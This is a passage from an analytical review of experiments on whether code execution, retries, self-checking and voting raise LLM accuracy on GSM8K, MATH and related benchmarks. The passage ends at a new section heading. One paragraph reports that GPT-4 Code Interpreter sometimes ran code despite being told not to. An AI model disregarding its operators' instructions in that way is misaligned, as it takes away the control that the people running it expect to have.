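When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in the example programs with single letters, Codex's score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained each letter brought it back to 69.0%. Variable names don't affect how a Python interpreter calculates, so the arithmetic was equally exact in all three conditions.

The tool arm scored 4.1 points below chain of thought's 63.1% when the example programs used single-letter names, and 8.7 points above it when they used good names. A researcher who used only single-letter names would have concluded that exact arithmetic did not help Codex.

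Comparing the two papers shows the same thing in a less artificial way. Both report results for text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, and both give its chain-of-thought score on GSM8K as 46.9%. The model scored 60.4% with Chen and colleagues' program prompt and 65.8% with Gao and colleagues' prompt, so the measured gap is 13.5 points in one paper and 18.9 in the other.

The gap also depends on how well the model writes code. The previous version, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with chain of thought and 8.6% with PAL. The next one, text-davinci-003, scored 65.3% and 69.8%. Across the three versions, PAL's lead over chain of thought goes from −17.9 to 18.9 to 4.5 points. The oldest model was probably bad at writing programs, and the newest had become much better at solving the problems in prose. The gap therefore isn't a good measure of how much help each model needed with arithmetic.

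### Correcting the arithmetic in a written solution

Applying a calculator to an ordinary chain of thought avoids most of these problems. The model writes its solution in prose, and the calculator recomputes the equations without changing the plan or the wording. Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this raised GSM8K scores by 2.3 points for Codex and 1.7 for PaLM-540B, a Google model. They contrast the 2.3 points with PAL's gain of 6.4. If these figures are taken at face value, correcting the arithmetic accounts for about a third of PAL's gain.

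The two gains start from different baselines, however. Chen and colleagues report that a calculator raised the score from 63.1% to 65.4%, which is slightly below the 65.6% that Gao and colleagues report for chain of thought with no calculator. Measured from 63.1%, the single-run program gains 8.5 points, and the calculator's 2.3 points are 27% of that. For text-davinci-002, the calculator added 2.7 points, which is 20% of that model's gain in the same paper.

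These shares are probably too low. Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's weak results to a rigid post-processing step that misses many of the calculations. For example, a model can miscalculate "half of the remaining 48 eggs" without writing an equation for the calculator to correct. The calculator also can't solve an equation for an unknown or repeat a step fifty times, as a program can. The 2.3 points are therefore a reasonable lower estimate of the errors in Codex's written arithmetic, but not of everything an interpreter can compute.

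### Forty samples in each arm

Some arithmetic errors are slips that the model would avoid on another try. Majority voting can remove these without an interpreter, because slips tend to produce different wrong answers while correct solutions agree. With 40 samples per problem, chain of thought scored 78.0% on GSM8K and PAL scored 80.4%, so voting narrowed the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4. Chen and colleagues reported similar scores, 78.0% without code and 80.0% with it.

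Well over half of the original gap disappeared once both arms had 40 samples. Codex could solve the problems that accounted for this drop unaided, so the single-run gap on them measured how reliably it reached the answer. The four points that disappeared may include more than arithmetic slips, because voting also removes misreadings and answers in the wrong format if they vary from sample to sample. The remaining 2.4 points could come from arithmetic, the program format or answer extraction. The closed-book score appears to come from an earlier paper on majority voting, so the sampling settings may not have matched exactly.

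An unmatched budget would have reversed the result. Forty closed-book samples scored 78.0%, which beats a single PAL program by six points.

Voting barely changed the gap between chain of thought and programs on financial questions. FinQA asks for calculations from company reports, where the numbers are often in the millions. With one sample, Codex scored 40.4% using chain of thought and 64.5% using programs. With 40 samples, it scored 44.4% and 68.1%. The gap went from 24.1 points to 23.7, and on the related ConvFinQA it went from 19.0 to 19.4. Chen and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to miscalculation of large numbers, which voting can't correct if the right result rarely appears in the samples.

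Grading is less of a concern here than usual, because Chen and colleagues accepted FinQA answers produced without code if they were within 0.1% of the reference. An answer of 12% would still be marked wrong if the reference were 0.12. Even with the relaxed grading, GPT-4 scored 58.2% on FinQA without code and 74.0% with it, a gap of 15.8 points. On GSM8K the gap was only 5.2 points (92.0% against 97.2%).

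### GSM-Hard

The FinQA result suggests testing the same word problems with larger numbers. Gao and colleagues did this in GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with chain of thought and 61.2% with PAL, a gap of 38.1 points. (The text of the paper gives 20.1% and 61.5%.) Also putting large numbers in the worked examples barely helped chain of thought, which rose from 23.3% to 23.8% in that comparison.

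Arithmetic probably accounts for most of the widening gap between PAL and chain of thought, but not all of it. PAL's own score fell by 10.8 points, although an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones. Codex must therefore have written different programs for some problems when the numbers were large. If large numbers disrupted its prose reasoning about as often, about 11 points of chain of thought's 42.5-point fall did not come from calculation, which leaves about 32 points for arithmetic.

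Gao and colleagues looked into this by comparing Codex's written reasoning on 25 questions in both versions. In 16 of the 25 the reasoning was nearly identical, and they concluded that the main failure was arithmetic. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The printed examples are also more mixed than the count suggests:

- A discount question supports the conclusion. Codex correctly set out to take 95% of $3,921,772.07 and got an answer about $5,000 too high.
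- A question about onions has identical reasoning too, but Codex multiplied 200 by 409,201 correctly.
- A question about contact lenses counts as identical although the reasoning changed. Codex ignored a 10% discount in the easy version and applied it in the hard one, and it got both versions wrong.

How the reference answers were made matters more, because PAL's own programs produced nearly all of them. Where PAL had solved the original question, Gao and colleagues put the new number into its program and ran it again. Where it hadn't, they sampled more programs until one gave the original answer, and then did the same. They worked out by hand the 50 questions, about 4% of the total, that were left after 100 attempts.

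This could favour PAL. A program that adds 2 and 2 when it should multiply them gets the right answer to the original question but the wrong one after the swap. That wrong answer becomes the reference, and Codex may well write the same faulty program in the test and get credit for it, while a correct closed-book solution would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found all of them correct, but that result is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 11%. Programs that matched the original answer only after many attempts are also more likely to have matched by coincidence. But even an 11% fault rate would explain less than a third of a 38-point gap.

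The number swaps also made some questions impossible. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the task is to find how many are yellow. The reference answer is presumably the negative number that the program prints, so a model that objected to the question would be marked wrong, while a program that simply did the arithmetic would be marked right.

Closed-book models still lost many points on GSM-Hard two years later. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports chain-of-thought scores for 14 models on GSM8K and GSM-Hard. GPT-4o scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM-Hard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.1% and 50.8%. On GSM-Hard, GPT-4o without a tool did about as well as Codex had done with one. Both may have lost some points on questions with a faulty reference answer or no sensible answer, so arithmetic errors may not account for the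 whole gap to 100%.

### The same program with a different executor

PAL and chain of thought differ both in how the solution is written and in what does the arithmetic. A cleaner design has the model write a program first and then varies only what executes it. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) did this with text-davinci-003. Either Python ran the program, or the model simulated it and wrote only the final answer, or the model simulated it and wrote down the values of the variables along the way. One of its test sets, BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of tasks chosen because language models find them difficult, and the scores here cover its algorithmic half.

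| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Program run by Python | 71% | 80% |
| Program simulated, values written down | 45% | 58% |
| Program simulated, answer only | 22% | 50% |
| Chain of thought, no program | 63% | 71% |
| Direct answer, no program | 16% | 41% |

The 22% is close to Gao and colleagues' 23.2%, which came from a different model. Writing down the values recovers 23 of the 49 points between that score and Python's. Nearly half of the interpreter's apparent benefit in that ablation therefore came from preventing the model from writing out its working.

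With the working restored, running the program in Python still scores 26 points higher than having the model simulate the same kind of program, but only 8 points higher than ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 18 points lower when it simulated a program than when it solved the problem its own way. The 26- and 8-point gaps are both correct, but only the 8-point gap is between the tool arm and the model's best result without the tool. Fixing the program removes one confound but puts the closed-book arm at a disadvantage, because the model has to simulate the program.

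Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On multi-step arithmetic, Python scored 100%, chain of thought scored 48%, and the model scored 0% when it simulated the program by writing out values. The simulation probably failed because the whole calculation fits on one line of code, so there are no intermediate values to write down. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, Python scored 97%, simulation 96% and chain of thought 100%, so the model could follow a chain of true and false values well. Python scored zero on two of the eleven algorithmic tasks because the generated code couldn't run. Without those two tasks, its average would be 98%.

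Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4 without worked examples, on all of BIG-Bench Hard. It scored 82% with Python, 75% when it simulated its code and 78% with chain of thought, so the advantage of a real interpreter over a simulated one fell to 7 points. The interpreter's result or error message went back to the model before it gave its final answer, so this test isn't a pure single-run design.

Sprague and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on GSM8K, GSM-Hard and two sets of logic problems. The model first wrote a formal plan, which was a Python program for the mathematics problems. In one condition the model then answered straight from the plan, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third a solver ran the plan. Answering straight from the plan gave little of the benefit of chain of thought, as in the two earlier studies. Using the solver gave better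 results than either chain of thought or working through the plan in most settings.

The plans weren't strictly the same, though, because Sprague and colleagues used PAL's prompts for the solver condition on mathematics and prompts from a different paper for the other two conditions. Changing the program prompt changed text-davinci-002's score by 5.4 points, so some of the difference between executors may come from the prompts.

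Programs that don't run, which Sprague and colleagues counted as wrong on both mathematics sets, bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The share of unusable outputs was below 10% in every condition without a solver, but with a solver it was higher for some models. The single-run design counts these failures against the tool arm, even when the model could have fixed the program from an error message.

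## The GPT-4 Code Interpreter study of code use and MATH accuracy

In August 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured how accuracy on MATH changes when a model can run code not at all, once, or any number of times. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which was offered in ChatGPT and can alternate between prose and short pieces of Python. Their headline result was a rise in MATH accuracy from 53.90%, the best earlier score, to 84.32%. They revised the paper for a conference in 2024, and most of the exact scores below come from that version.

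### Four prompts for one system

Zhou and colleagues gave the system the same problems with four different prompts. They introduced Code Usage Frequency, the number of times the model runs code while solving a problem, to compare the prompts.

| Prompt | Instruction added to the problem | Accuracy | Code Usage Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | "You are not allowed to use any code." | 60.80% | almost 0 |
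| One block | "You can use code only 1 time." | 67.58% | about 1 |
| Unrestricted | none | 69.69% | above 1 |
| Check by code | use code in every sub-step, then verify the answer with code | 73.54% | highest |

The last column is vague because the paper shows the frequencies only as points on charts with an axis from 0 to 3.

The one-block prompt imitates PAL, except that the model reads its program's output before it answers. It can then turn a decimal into a fraction or detect an impossible result, but it can't run any more code.

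Allowing one block of code raised MATH accuracy by 6.78 points (6.9 in the August version), and removing the limit raised it by another 2.11. A single block therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 8.89-point difference between no code and unrestricted code.

This fits poorly with the paper's explanation, which attributes the system's success to running code, evaluating the results and correcting the solution when they look unreasonable. Corrections that need another execution can only contribute to the last 2.11 points. Some of that gain may also come from splitting up the code, since Zhou and colleagues suggest that short pieces of code between steps of prose work better than one long program. If each prompt ran once on all 5,000 test problems, 2.11 points is a little over two standard errors, so even the combined effect of the two changes is uncertain.

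### What the model got wrong with less code

The paper prints three problems that the model solved only without restrictions. One is to find the x that satisfies 3^(2x) + 19 = 10^x. The answer is 2, since 81 + 19 = 100.

With no code allowed, the model gave no answer. It replied that such equations usually need numerical methods and offered to describe one. Trying x = 1 and x = 2 by hand would have solved the problem, so this failure is weak evidence about what the network can compute. The ban seems to have made the model less likely to attempt a solution.

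With one block of code, the model called an equation solver, which stopped at 1.0018. At that value the left side of the equation is about 28 and the right side about 10, so it isn't a solution, but the model rounded it to 1.00 and finished. With unrestricted code, the solver also failed at first, returning 0. The model substituted 0 into the equation, found that the sides didn't match, changed the solver's starting point and got 2. The retry clearly helped here, but the model retried only because it had checked the result.

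Another problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two positive integers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and least common multiple is 126. Their product must be 756. Without code, the model listed pairs of factors of 756 and chose 21 + 36 = 57, overlooking 27 + 28 = 55 on its list. With one code block, its program found 55, the smallest sum of any such pair. But both answers ignored the condition that the numbers must be multiples of 6. With unrestricted code, the model wrote down that condition before searching and found the correct answer, 18 + 42 = 60.

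The interpreter corrected the mistake in comparing sums, but the answer was still wrong. Writing prose between two pieces of code may have helped the model remember the condition, or the model may have remembered it by luck. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples because the unrestricted prompt did better on them, so the examples can't show how often either happens.

The model also ran code occasionally in the no-code condition, despite the instruction not to, mostly on the hardest problems. This would raise the no-code score, while giving up on problems like the equation would lower it. The paper gives no count of either, though it describes the remaining code use as negligible.

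### Checking an answer by running code

The fourth prompt is the paper's main proposal, code-based self-verification. The model's check has one of three outcomes:

- True: the model gives the answer as final.
- False: it revises the solution and checks again, until a check comes out True.
- Uncertain: it found no good way to check, and gives the answer anyway.

In one example, the task is to find the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000/x⁴ is less than 1. The model computed the fourth root of 100,000,000 and proposed the result, 100. Its check substituted 100 into the inequality and returned False because the expression equals 1. The model then tried 101, and the check returned True. The calculations in the first attempt were correct, but the model had overlooked the "less than" condition.

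In a random sample of 50 solutions, half of the checks consisted of substituting the answer into the problem, and the rest of solving the problem by a different method, going over the steps again or computing an approximation.

The model doesn't always revise its answer after a check fails. In a problem about the angle between two line segments, it got 60° when the correct answer was 120°. Its check returned False, but the model treated the check as wrong and kept 60°.

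Another attempt at the same problem reached 120° and a verdict of True, but the check was nearly worthless because it only put the angle back into the formula the model had used to calculate it from the two vectors. The wrong answer of 60°, which came from reversing one of the vectors, would also have passed. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) later found the same weakness in harder programming tasks. It examined 249 failed attempts by agents to write engineering software, and in 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption.

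### Checking in words

To find out whether the code mattered, Zhou and colleagues also asked the model to verify its answers in natural language. It could still use code to solve the problem. Overall accuracy was 69.29%, compared with 69.69% when nobody asked for a check. That is a difference of about 20 problems in 5,000, well within chance. Accuracy by subject was as follows:

| Subject | No check requested | Check in words | Check by code |
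|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate algebra | 50.1% | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Precalculus | 51.5% | 48.7% | 53.9% |
| Geometry | 53.4% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Number theory | 77.2% | 79.9% | 85.6% |
| Counting and probability | 70.6% | 72.5% | 77.3% |
| Prealgebra | 86.3% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Algebra | 83.6% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| **Overall** | **69.69%** | **69.29%** | **73.54%** |

One example in the paper shows how a check in words can fail. Asked to add up 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for every n from 8 to 23, the model used a wrong formula for the sum and got 302,064 instead of 327,680. When asked to verify this answer, it wrote that it couldn't do the sum without a calculator or a programming language, but that the method looked right, and returned True. Adding the sixteen terms with one line of Python would have exposed the error.

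The gain from checking by code ranges from 8.4 points in number theory to 0.2 in prealgebra. Room for improvement explains little of this variation, because geometry had plenty of room to improve and gained only 0.6 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry problems often require understanding images. The ease of checking probably matters as well. A number theory answer is usually an integer that a program can test against the stated conditions, but a program that tests a geometry answer needs a correct description of the figure, which the language model may already have got wrong.

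Some of the 3.85-point overall gain could come from solving the problem with more code rather than from checking. The full prompt includes the instruction "Solve the problem using code interpreter step by step, even in every sub-step" before the request for verification. The test with checks in words would show whether the extra code contributed if its prompt had the same instruction about sub-steps, but the paper doesn't print that prompt. The model did score 4.25 points higher with the prompt for code than with the prompt for checks in words, so requesting a check was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

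### How far to trust a True verdict

When the model's check returned True, its answer was right 95.88% of the time, averaged over five runs. Zhou and colleagues infer that accuracy could be much higher if the check returned True for more solutions.

That doesn't follow, because the solutions the model marks True are not a random sample. The model tends to get both the solution and the check right on easy problems, but it may get both wrong on hard ones. Pushing it to reach a True verdict on hard problems would probably make it mark more wrong solutions True.

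The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many solutions received a True verdict. The checks had a recall of 79.11%, meaning that they marked about 79% of the correct answers with a True or False verdict as True. Since 73.54% of all answers were correct, correct answers marked True made up at most 0.7911 × 73.54% = 58.2% of the total. Dividing by the precision of 0.9588 gives at most 61% of solutions with a True verdict. At least 39% of the remaining solutions were also correct.

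Zhou and colleagues also judged the first solution and the check separately on 100 problems. Both were right in 76 cases. Of the 19 wrong solutions, the model fixed 7 after a correct check, and in the other 12 the check was wrong too. In the remaining 5 cases, a faulty check failed to recognize a right solution. These faulty checks may have made the model abandon some right answers, so the net gain in this sample is between 2 and 7 problems, which is consistent with the measured 3.85 points.

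### Weighting votes by the verdict

The verdicts can also improve majority voting. The model solves each problem k times, and solution i produces an answer aᵢ and a verdict vᵢ. Zhou and colleagues give each candidate answer a the score

Score(a) = Σ_v w_v × #{i : aᵢ = a and vᵢ = v},

where v runs over True, Uncertain and False, and #{…} is the number of solutions that fit the description. The answer with the highest score wins. The weights in their example are 1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain and 0.2 for False. If all three weights are equal, the method reduces to ordinary voting.

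The study's example is to find the 39th decimal digit of 1/19, which is 2. Four of ten solutions give 2, with three True verdicts and one Uncertain. The other six give 5, with one True, one Uncertain and four False. Ordinary voting picks 5 by six votes to four. Weighted by verdict, 2 scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and 5 scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, so weighted voting picks the correct answer.

The weights made little difference, and most of the benefit came from sampling 16 solutions per problem. With that many solutions, checking by code and ordinary voting reached 83.54%, and the weights raised this to 84.32%. The verdicts do carry some information, because giving False verdicts the largest weight produced worse results than ordinary voting.

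Voting also added nearly the same amount with or without checking. It raised accuracy by 10.19 points, from 69.69% to 79.88%, when the prompt did not ask for checking, and by 10.00 points when the model checked its answers with code. The share of the total gain credited to each step therefore hardly depends on which is added first, unlike the shares for code execution and written steps in PAL.

### Where the 30 points came from

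The rise from 53.90% to 84.32% is 30.42 points. Of this, 15.79 points came from changing the system and its prompting, 3.85 from the prompt for code-based checking, and 10.78 from sampling and voting. The scores for the four prompts and for ordinary voting allow a finer breakdown:

| Condition | Accuracy | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only, with hints | 53.90% | |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, no code | 60.80% | 6.90 |
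| One block of code | 67.58% | 6.78 |
| Unrestricted code | 69.69% | 2.11 |
| Check by code | 73.54% | 3.85 |
| 16 samples, ordinary vote | 83.54% | 10.00 |
| Votes weighted by verdict | 84.32% | 0.78 |

The first 6.90 points came with almost no code execution and reflect several differences between two studies. (The August version's figure for the effect of one block is nearly the same by coincidence.) The 53.90% comes from *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API with worked examples in the prompt, while Zhou and colleagues used a later system in ChatGPT and gave it no examples.

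The baseline also involved repeated attempts. If GPT-4 had answered 62 to the bakery problem, Zheng and colleagues would have asked the question again with the hint that the answer is near 62, and continued until two answers in a row agreed. This raised GPT-4's score on MATH from 50.3% to 53.9%. The 15.79-point difference is therefore between at least two attempts without tools and one attempt that could run code several times. The two scores also come from different papers, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe how they extracted and graded the answers for their own score, so some of the difference could come from grading.

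The interpreter's advantage looks larger when the baseline is plain GPT-4. The Decoder's news report *GPT-4 Code Interpreter smashes maths benchmarks, hits new SOTA* compared the system's 69.7% with plain GPT-4's 42.2%, as the paper itself does. The difference is 27.5 points, but the system gained 18.6 of them even when instructed not to use code, which leaves 8.9 for code use. Attributing all 27.5 points to GPT-4's inability to compute would overestimate that effect by a factor of about three, even if exact arithmetic accounted for every point gained from code.

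The study's fairest measure of the tool's effect is the 8.89-point gap between no code and unrestricted code, because both conditions use the same system and problems. Voting over sixteen samples added more than that. Zhou and colleagues didn't try voting without code, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain if both conditions used the same number of samples. For Codex on GSM8K, voting had reduced the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4.

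### Does more code cause better answers?

Accuracy rises with Code Usage Frequency across the four prompts, at every difficulty level and in every subject. The August version of the paper presented this as proof that more code use makes the model more accurate. The 2024 version claimed only "a possible positive correlation", though it still suggested that repeated code use might be an important reason for the system's success on hard problems.

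Each curve in these charts has only four points, one for each prompt. The thirteen curves (five levels, seven subjects and the total) all come from the same four experiments, so they are not independent tests. The prompts also change more than the number of code executions. The ban on code can make the model give up, the one-block limit prevents retries, and the last prompt includes an instruction to check the answer. Any of these could affect accuracy, whether or not the number of executions does.

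Comparing problems under a single prompt avoids this difficulty. The paper has an appendix that allows this comparison, though Zhou and colleagues compiled it to show which Python packages the model used. SymPy appeared 0.3907 times per correct solution and 0.3323 times per piece of code in those solutions. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average of 1.18 pieces of code per correct solution. For wrong solutions, the figures are 0.4724 and 0.3194, which gives 1.48. Two other common packages give the same averages. The appendix doesn't name the prompt, but its totals imply that about 68% of the solutions were right, which is close to the unrestricted prompt's score.

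If this reading of the table is correct, wrong solutions contained about a quarter more code than right ones. More code therefore goes with lower accuracy within one prompt, although it goes with higher accuracy across prompts.

Zhou and colleagues found that the model uses more code on harder problems, where it also makes more mistakes, so lower accuracy alongside more code doesn't mean that code does harm. Mistakes also lead to further executions. In one of their examples, a bus comes every 20 minutes from 5:13, and the problem asks how long Jerry must wait if he arrives at 8:35. The model's first program printed −311 minutes. Its next two both printed 331, which is impossible with a bus every 20 minutes. The fourth took a simpler approach and printed 18, the right answer. Code Usage Frequency was high for this problem because the first three attempts failed.

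Some of the extra executions fix problems that the code created. Asked to write the repeating decimal 0.545454… as a fraction, the model tried to subtract one equation from another in a way that Python doesn't allow, and got an error message. The corrected version gave another decimal, 0.545454545454545, so the model ran another command to convert it to 6/11. By hand, the problem takes one line, because the decimal equals 54/99. The paper rightly presents this as successful self-debugging, but a model without code tools would have had nothing to debug.

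*SymCode* (2025), which also has models solve mathematics by writing and correcting code, treats the number of corrections almost in the opposite way. It reports the share of problems on which the model enters the correction loop, and takes a higher share as a sign that the model writes code less well at the first attempt.

Zhou and colleagues, rather than the model, chose the prompts, so comparing results across prompts gives some evidence about cause and effect. Allowing the system to run one block of code raised its accuracy by several points, and allowing it to run more raised accuracy a little further. Asking it to use code in every step and to check its work with code helped more than asking it to check in words. These comparisons don't measure the effect of one more execution or separate the benefit of exact arithmetic from that of reconsidering after seeing an output.

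### Tests on other models

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in August that they had studied only one system. For the 2024 version, they tried the checking prompt on two open models. CodeLlama-34B improved from 28.96% to 37.60% on GSM8K and from 9.12% to 13.36% on MATH, and the 7-billion-parameter version gained 3 to 4 points on each. Because both models started out weak, the instruction to work step by step with code could have helped as much as the check. *MathCoder* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, had also credited code feedback but said that open models of the time weren't good enough at coding or reasoning to benefit from it.

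A related technique also gave modest gains on newer models. *ExeCRE* (2026) runs candidate programs on slightly altered inputs and uses their agreement to estimate whether the code is reliable. Compared with simply running the program, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.28% to 92.96% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 75.16% to 78.85% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains suggest that execution can help to judge an answer, but the study doesn't test whether more frequent execution is better.

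Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later test of the prompt experiment in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*. They compared prompts that required text or code against OpenAI's Code Interpreter, and also tested the interpreter with an instruction to use code. When the prompt required code, the program ran only once and the model didn't see the output. Each score is based on more than 300 trials, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

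| Model and test | Text only | Code only | Interpreter | Interpreter, told to use code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH geometry | 73% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 80% | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH geometry | 72% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH counting and probability | 92% | 78% | 83% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM-Hard | 72% | 77% | 73% | 52% |

The steady rise seen in the 2023 study doesn't reappear. GPT-4o-mini scored 9 points lower on counting and probability with the interpreter than with text alone. Telling it to use code seems to have helped on the MATH problems, but its score on GSM-Hard fell by 21 points. A fall that large may be due to a problem with the output, since the same model scored 77% when it had to answer with a program.

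The benefit of code was much clearer when calculation was the whole task. When asked to multiply large numbers, GPT-4o scored 38% in text, 84% with the interpreter and 100% when told to use it. Chen and colleagues found that it answered easy multiplications in text, wrote code for very hard ones, and made its errors on those in between, which it tried to do without code. Using code more often would have raised its accuracy on these. But how often a model uses code is still a poor guide to its accuracy across problems, because GPT-4o got both the easy and the very hard multiplications right with very different amounts of code.

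Newer models may also check their answers without a special prompt, which would shrink the difference between the unrestricted and checking conditions. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) counted rechecking phrases and blocks of Python in the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, and found that how often they appeared depended on which problem the model had trained on.

MATH is easy for current models. The May 2026 comparison of scorers measured Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 96.35% on MATH-500 in text alone. GPT-4 Code Interpreter needed code, checks and 16 samples per problem to reach 84.32% on the full test. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because MATH-500 is a part of that test and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. Still, many of the problems that GPT-4 solved only with those aids in 2023 can probably be solved without them.

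## Experiments that separate retries from execution feedback

When code crashes in a looped tool arm, the model gets both another attempt and an error message. The GPT-4 Code Interpreter study could not separate their effects, because its unrestricted prompt allowed both and its one-block limit ruled out both. The distinction matters because an experimenter could also give a closed-book arm extra attempts, but error messages require running the code. Later experiments gave models retries without feedback, uninformative feedback, or fresh attempts in place of repairs.

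### How much a retry is worth

A system can detect when code crashes, but almost every mistake in a written solution goes undetected because nothing runs the text. A system that retries after detected failures will therefore retry often in the tool arm and hardly ever in the closed-book arm.

Suppose that each attempt independently gives a correct result with probability p and a visible failure with probability e. The remaining probability, 1 − p − e, is that of a silent error. The model tries again only after a visible failure, and it has up to k attempts. It succeeds on the first with probability p, on the second with probability ep (a visible failure, then a success), on the third with probability e²p, and so on. The total is

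P(success) = p + ep + e²p + … + e^(k−1)p = p(1 − e^k)/(1 − e).

With p = 0.6, e = 0.2 and k = 3, this is 0.6 × 0.992 / 0.8 = 0.744. Accuracy rises from 60% to 74.4%, although each attempt is no more likely to be correct. Silent errors also rise, from 20% to 24.8%, because some retries end in one. More attempts would add little, since accuracy approaches p/(1 − e), or 75%, as k grows. The model makes only 1.24 attempts per problem on average, so the extra attempts are easy to overlook.

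If the closed-book arm also gets 60% of the problems right, but all its errors are silent, the measured gap is 14.4 points and disappears when the tool arm loses its retries. Execution may still have helped. Programs that ran were right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for written solutions, so crashes may have offset a benefit from exact arithmetic. In that case, the tool arm's retries would partly be making up for crashes that code had introduced.

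Some closed-book failures can also be detected automatically. When Zhou and colleagues banned code, GPT-4 responded to one equation by offering to describe numerical methods and gave no answer. A script can detect a missing answer as easily as a crash, and a matched retry budget would let the model try again in both cases.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula assumes independent attempts, which is optimistic. A problem that a model has failed once is probably harder than average, and a model given its old program may write nearly the same one again.

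Suppose the program always crashes on a tenth of the problems. On the rest, it is right two thirds of the time and crashes one time in nine. First attempts still give 60% correct results and 20% crashes overall, but three attempts now give 67.4% correct, so the gain falls from 14.4 points to 7.4. If every crash happened again on every retry, there would be no gain.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer GSM8K problems, then review and redo each answer for up to two more rounds. In one version, they stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference, so every wrong answer was a visible failure. That makes e = 1 − p, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k. GPT-3.5 got 75.9% right at first. Three independent attempts at that rate would reach 98.6%, but the actual score was 84.3%. The retries fixed only about a third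 of the wrong answers.

The value of one retry is more realistically e × q, where q is the chance that the retry succeeds given that the earlier attempt failed visibly. Feedback helps to the extent that it raises q above what it would be for a fresh attempt at the same problem. Comparing a repaired attempt with no second attempt measures the value of the whole retry, so isolating the value of the feedback requires a comparison with a fresh attempt.

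### Reviewing an answer without feedback

Stopping at the right answer requires already knowing it. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues took the reference away and let the models decide for themselves whether to keep their answers. All four models did worse after reviewing their GSM8K answers than before:

| Model | First answer (1 call) | After one review (3 calls) | After two reviews (5 calls) |
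|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Only GPT-3.5 took the full test. The others answered 200 questions, so GPT-4's 6.5-point drop amounts to 13 questions. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point with a different review prompt, which suggests that part of its loss with the other prompt came from the wording.

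GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed the answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. After two rounds, it scored 74.7% without the reference answer and 84.3% when the reference answer was used to decide when to stop, a difference of 9.6 points. A crash gives a tool arm some of the same benefit, because it prompts a retry only on a problem the model has not yet solved. Asking the model to review every answer also gives it the chance to change right answers to wrong ones.

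The same paper includes an early comparison of multi-agent debate and majority voting with matched numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read each other's solutions and revise their own. An older version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one response, 83.0% after a debate with nine responses, and 88.2% with majority voting over nine independent solutions. Voting over only three solutions scored 82.5%, nearly as high as the nine-response debate. A closed-book arm that has to match a tool arm's number of calls should therefore probably use them for independent solutions. Asking these models to review their work would have been a weak baseline, and asking GPT-4 Code Interpreter to verify in words did not help it on MATH either.

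Reviewing answers in words seems to work better for newer models. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, gave four recent models 170 competition problems and tried several ways of correcting their first answers. In one of these, Self-Refine, a model criticizes and rewrites its own solution without tools. Up to three rounds of this raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%, and all four models improved. Of the 680 answers, Self-Refine corrected 68 wrong ones and made 13 right ones wrong.

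The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without outside feedback is therefore too strong as a general rule in 2026. Some of the difference may come from the problems. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so revision could fix few answers and make many worse, whereas more than half of the initial answers to the competition problems were wrong. Zou and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so each round of criticism gave the models more room to reason. They counted missing answers as wrong, so a later round could raise the score just by supplying an answer where there had been none.

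It's unclear whether self-review now beats voting with the same amount of compute. In the study, voting over three solutions scored 39.6% on average, below the models' first answers. But Zou and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time. Three solutions produced this way will be nearly identical, so a vote can't remove many errors.

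### Repairing a program or writing a new one

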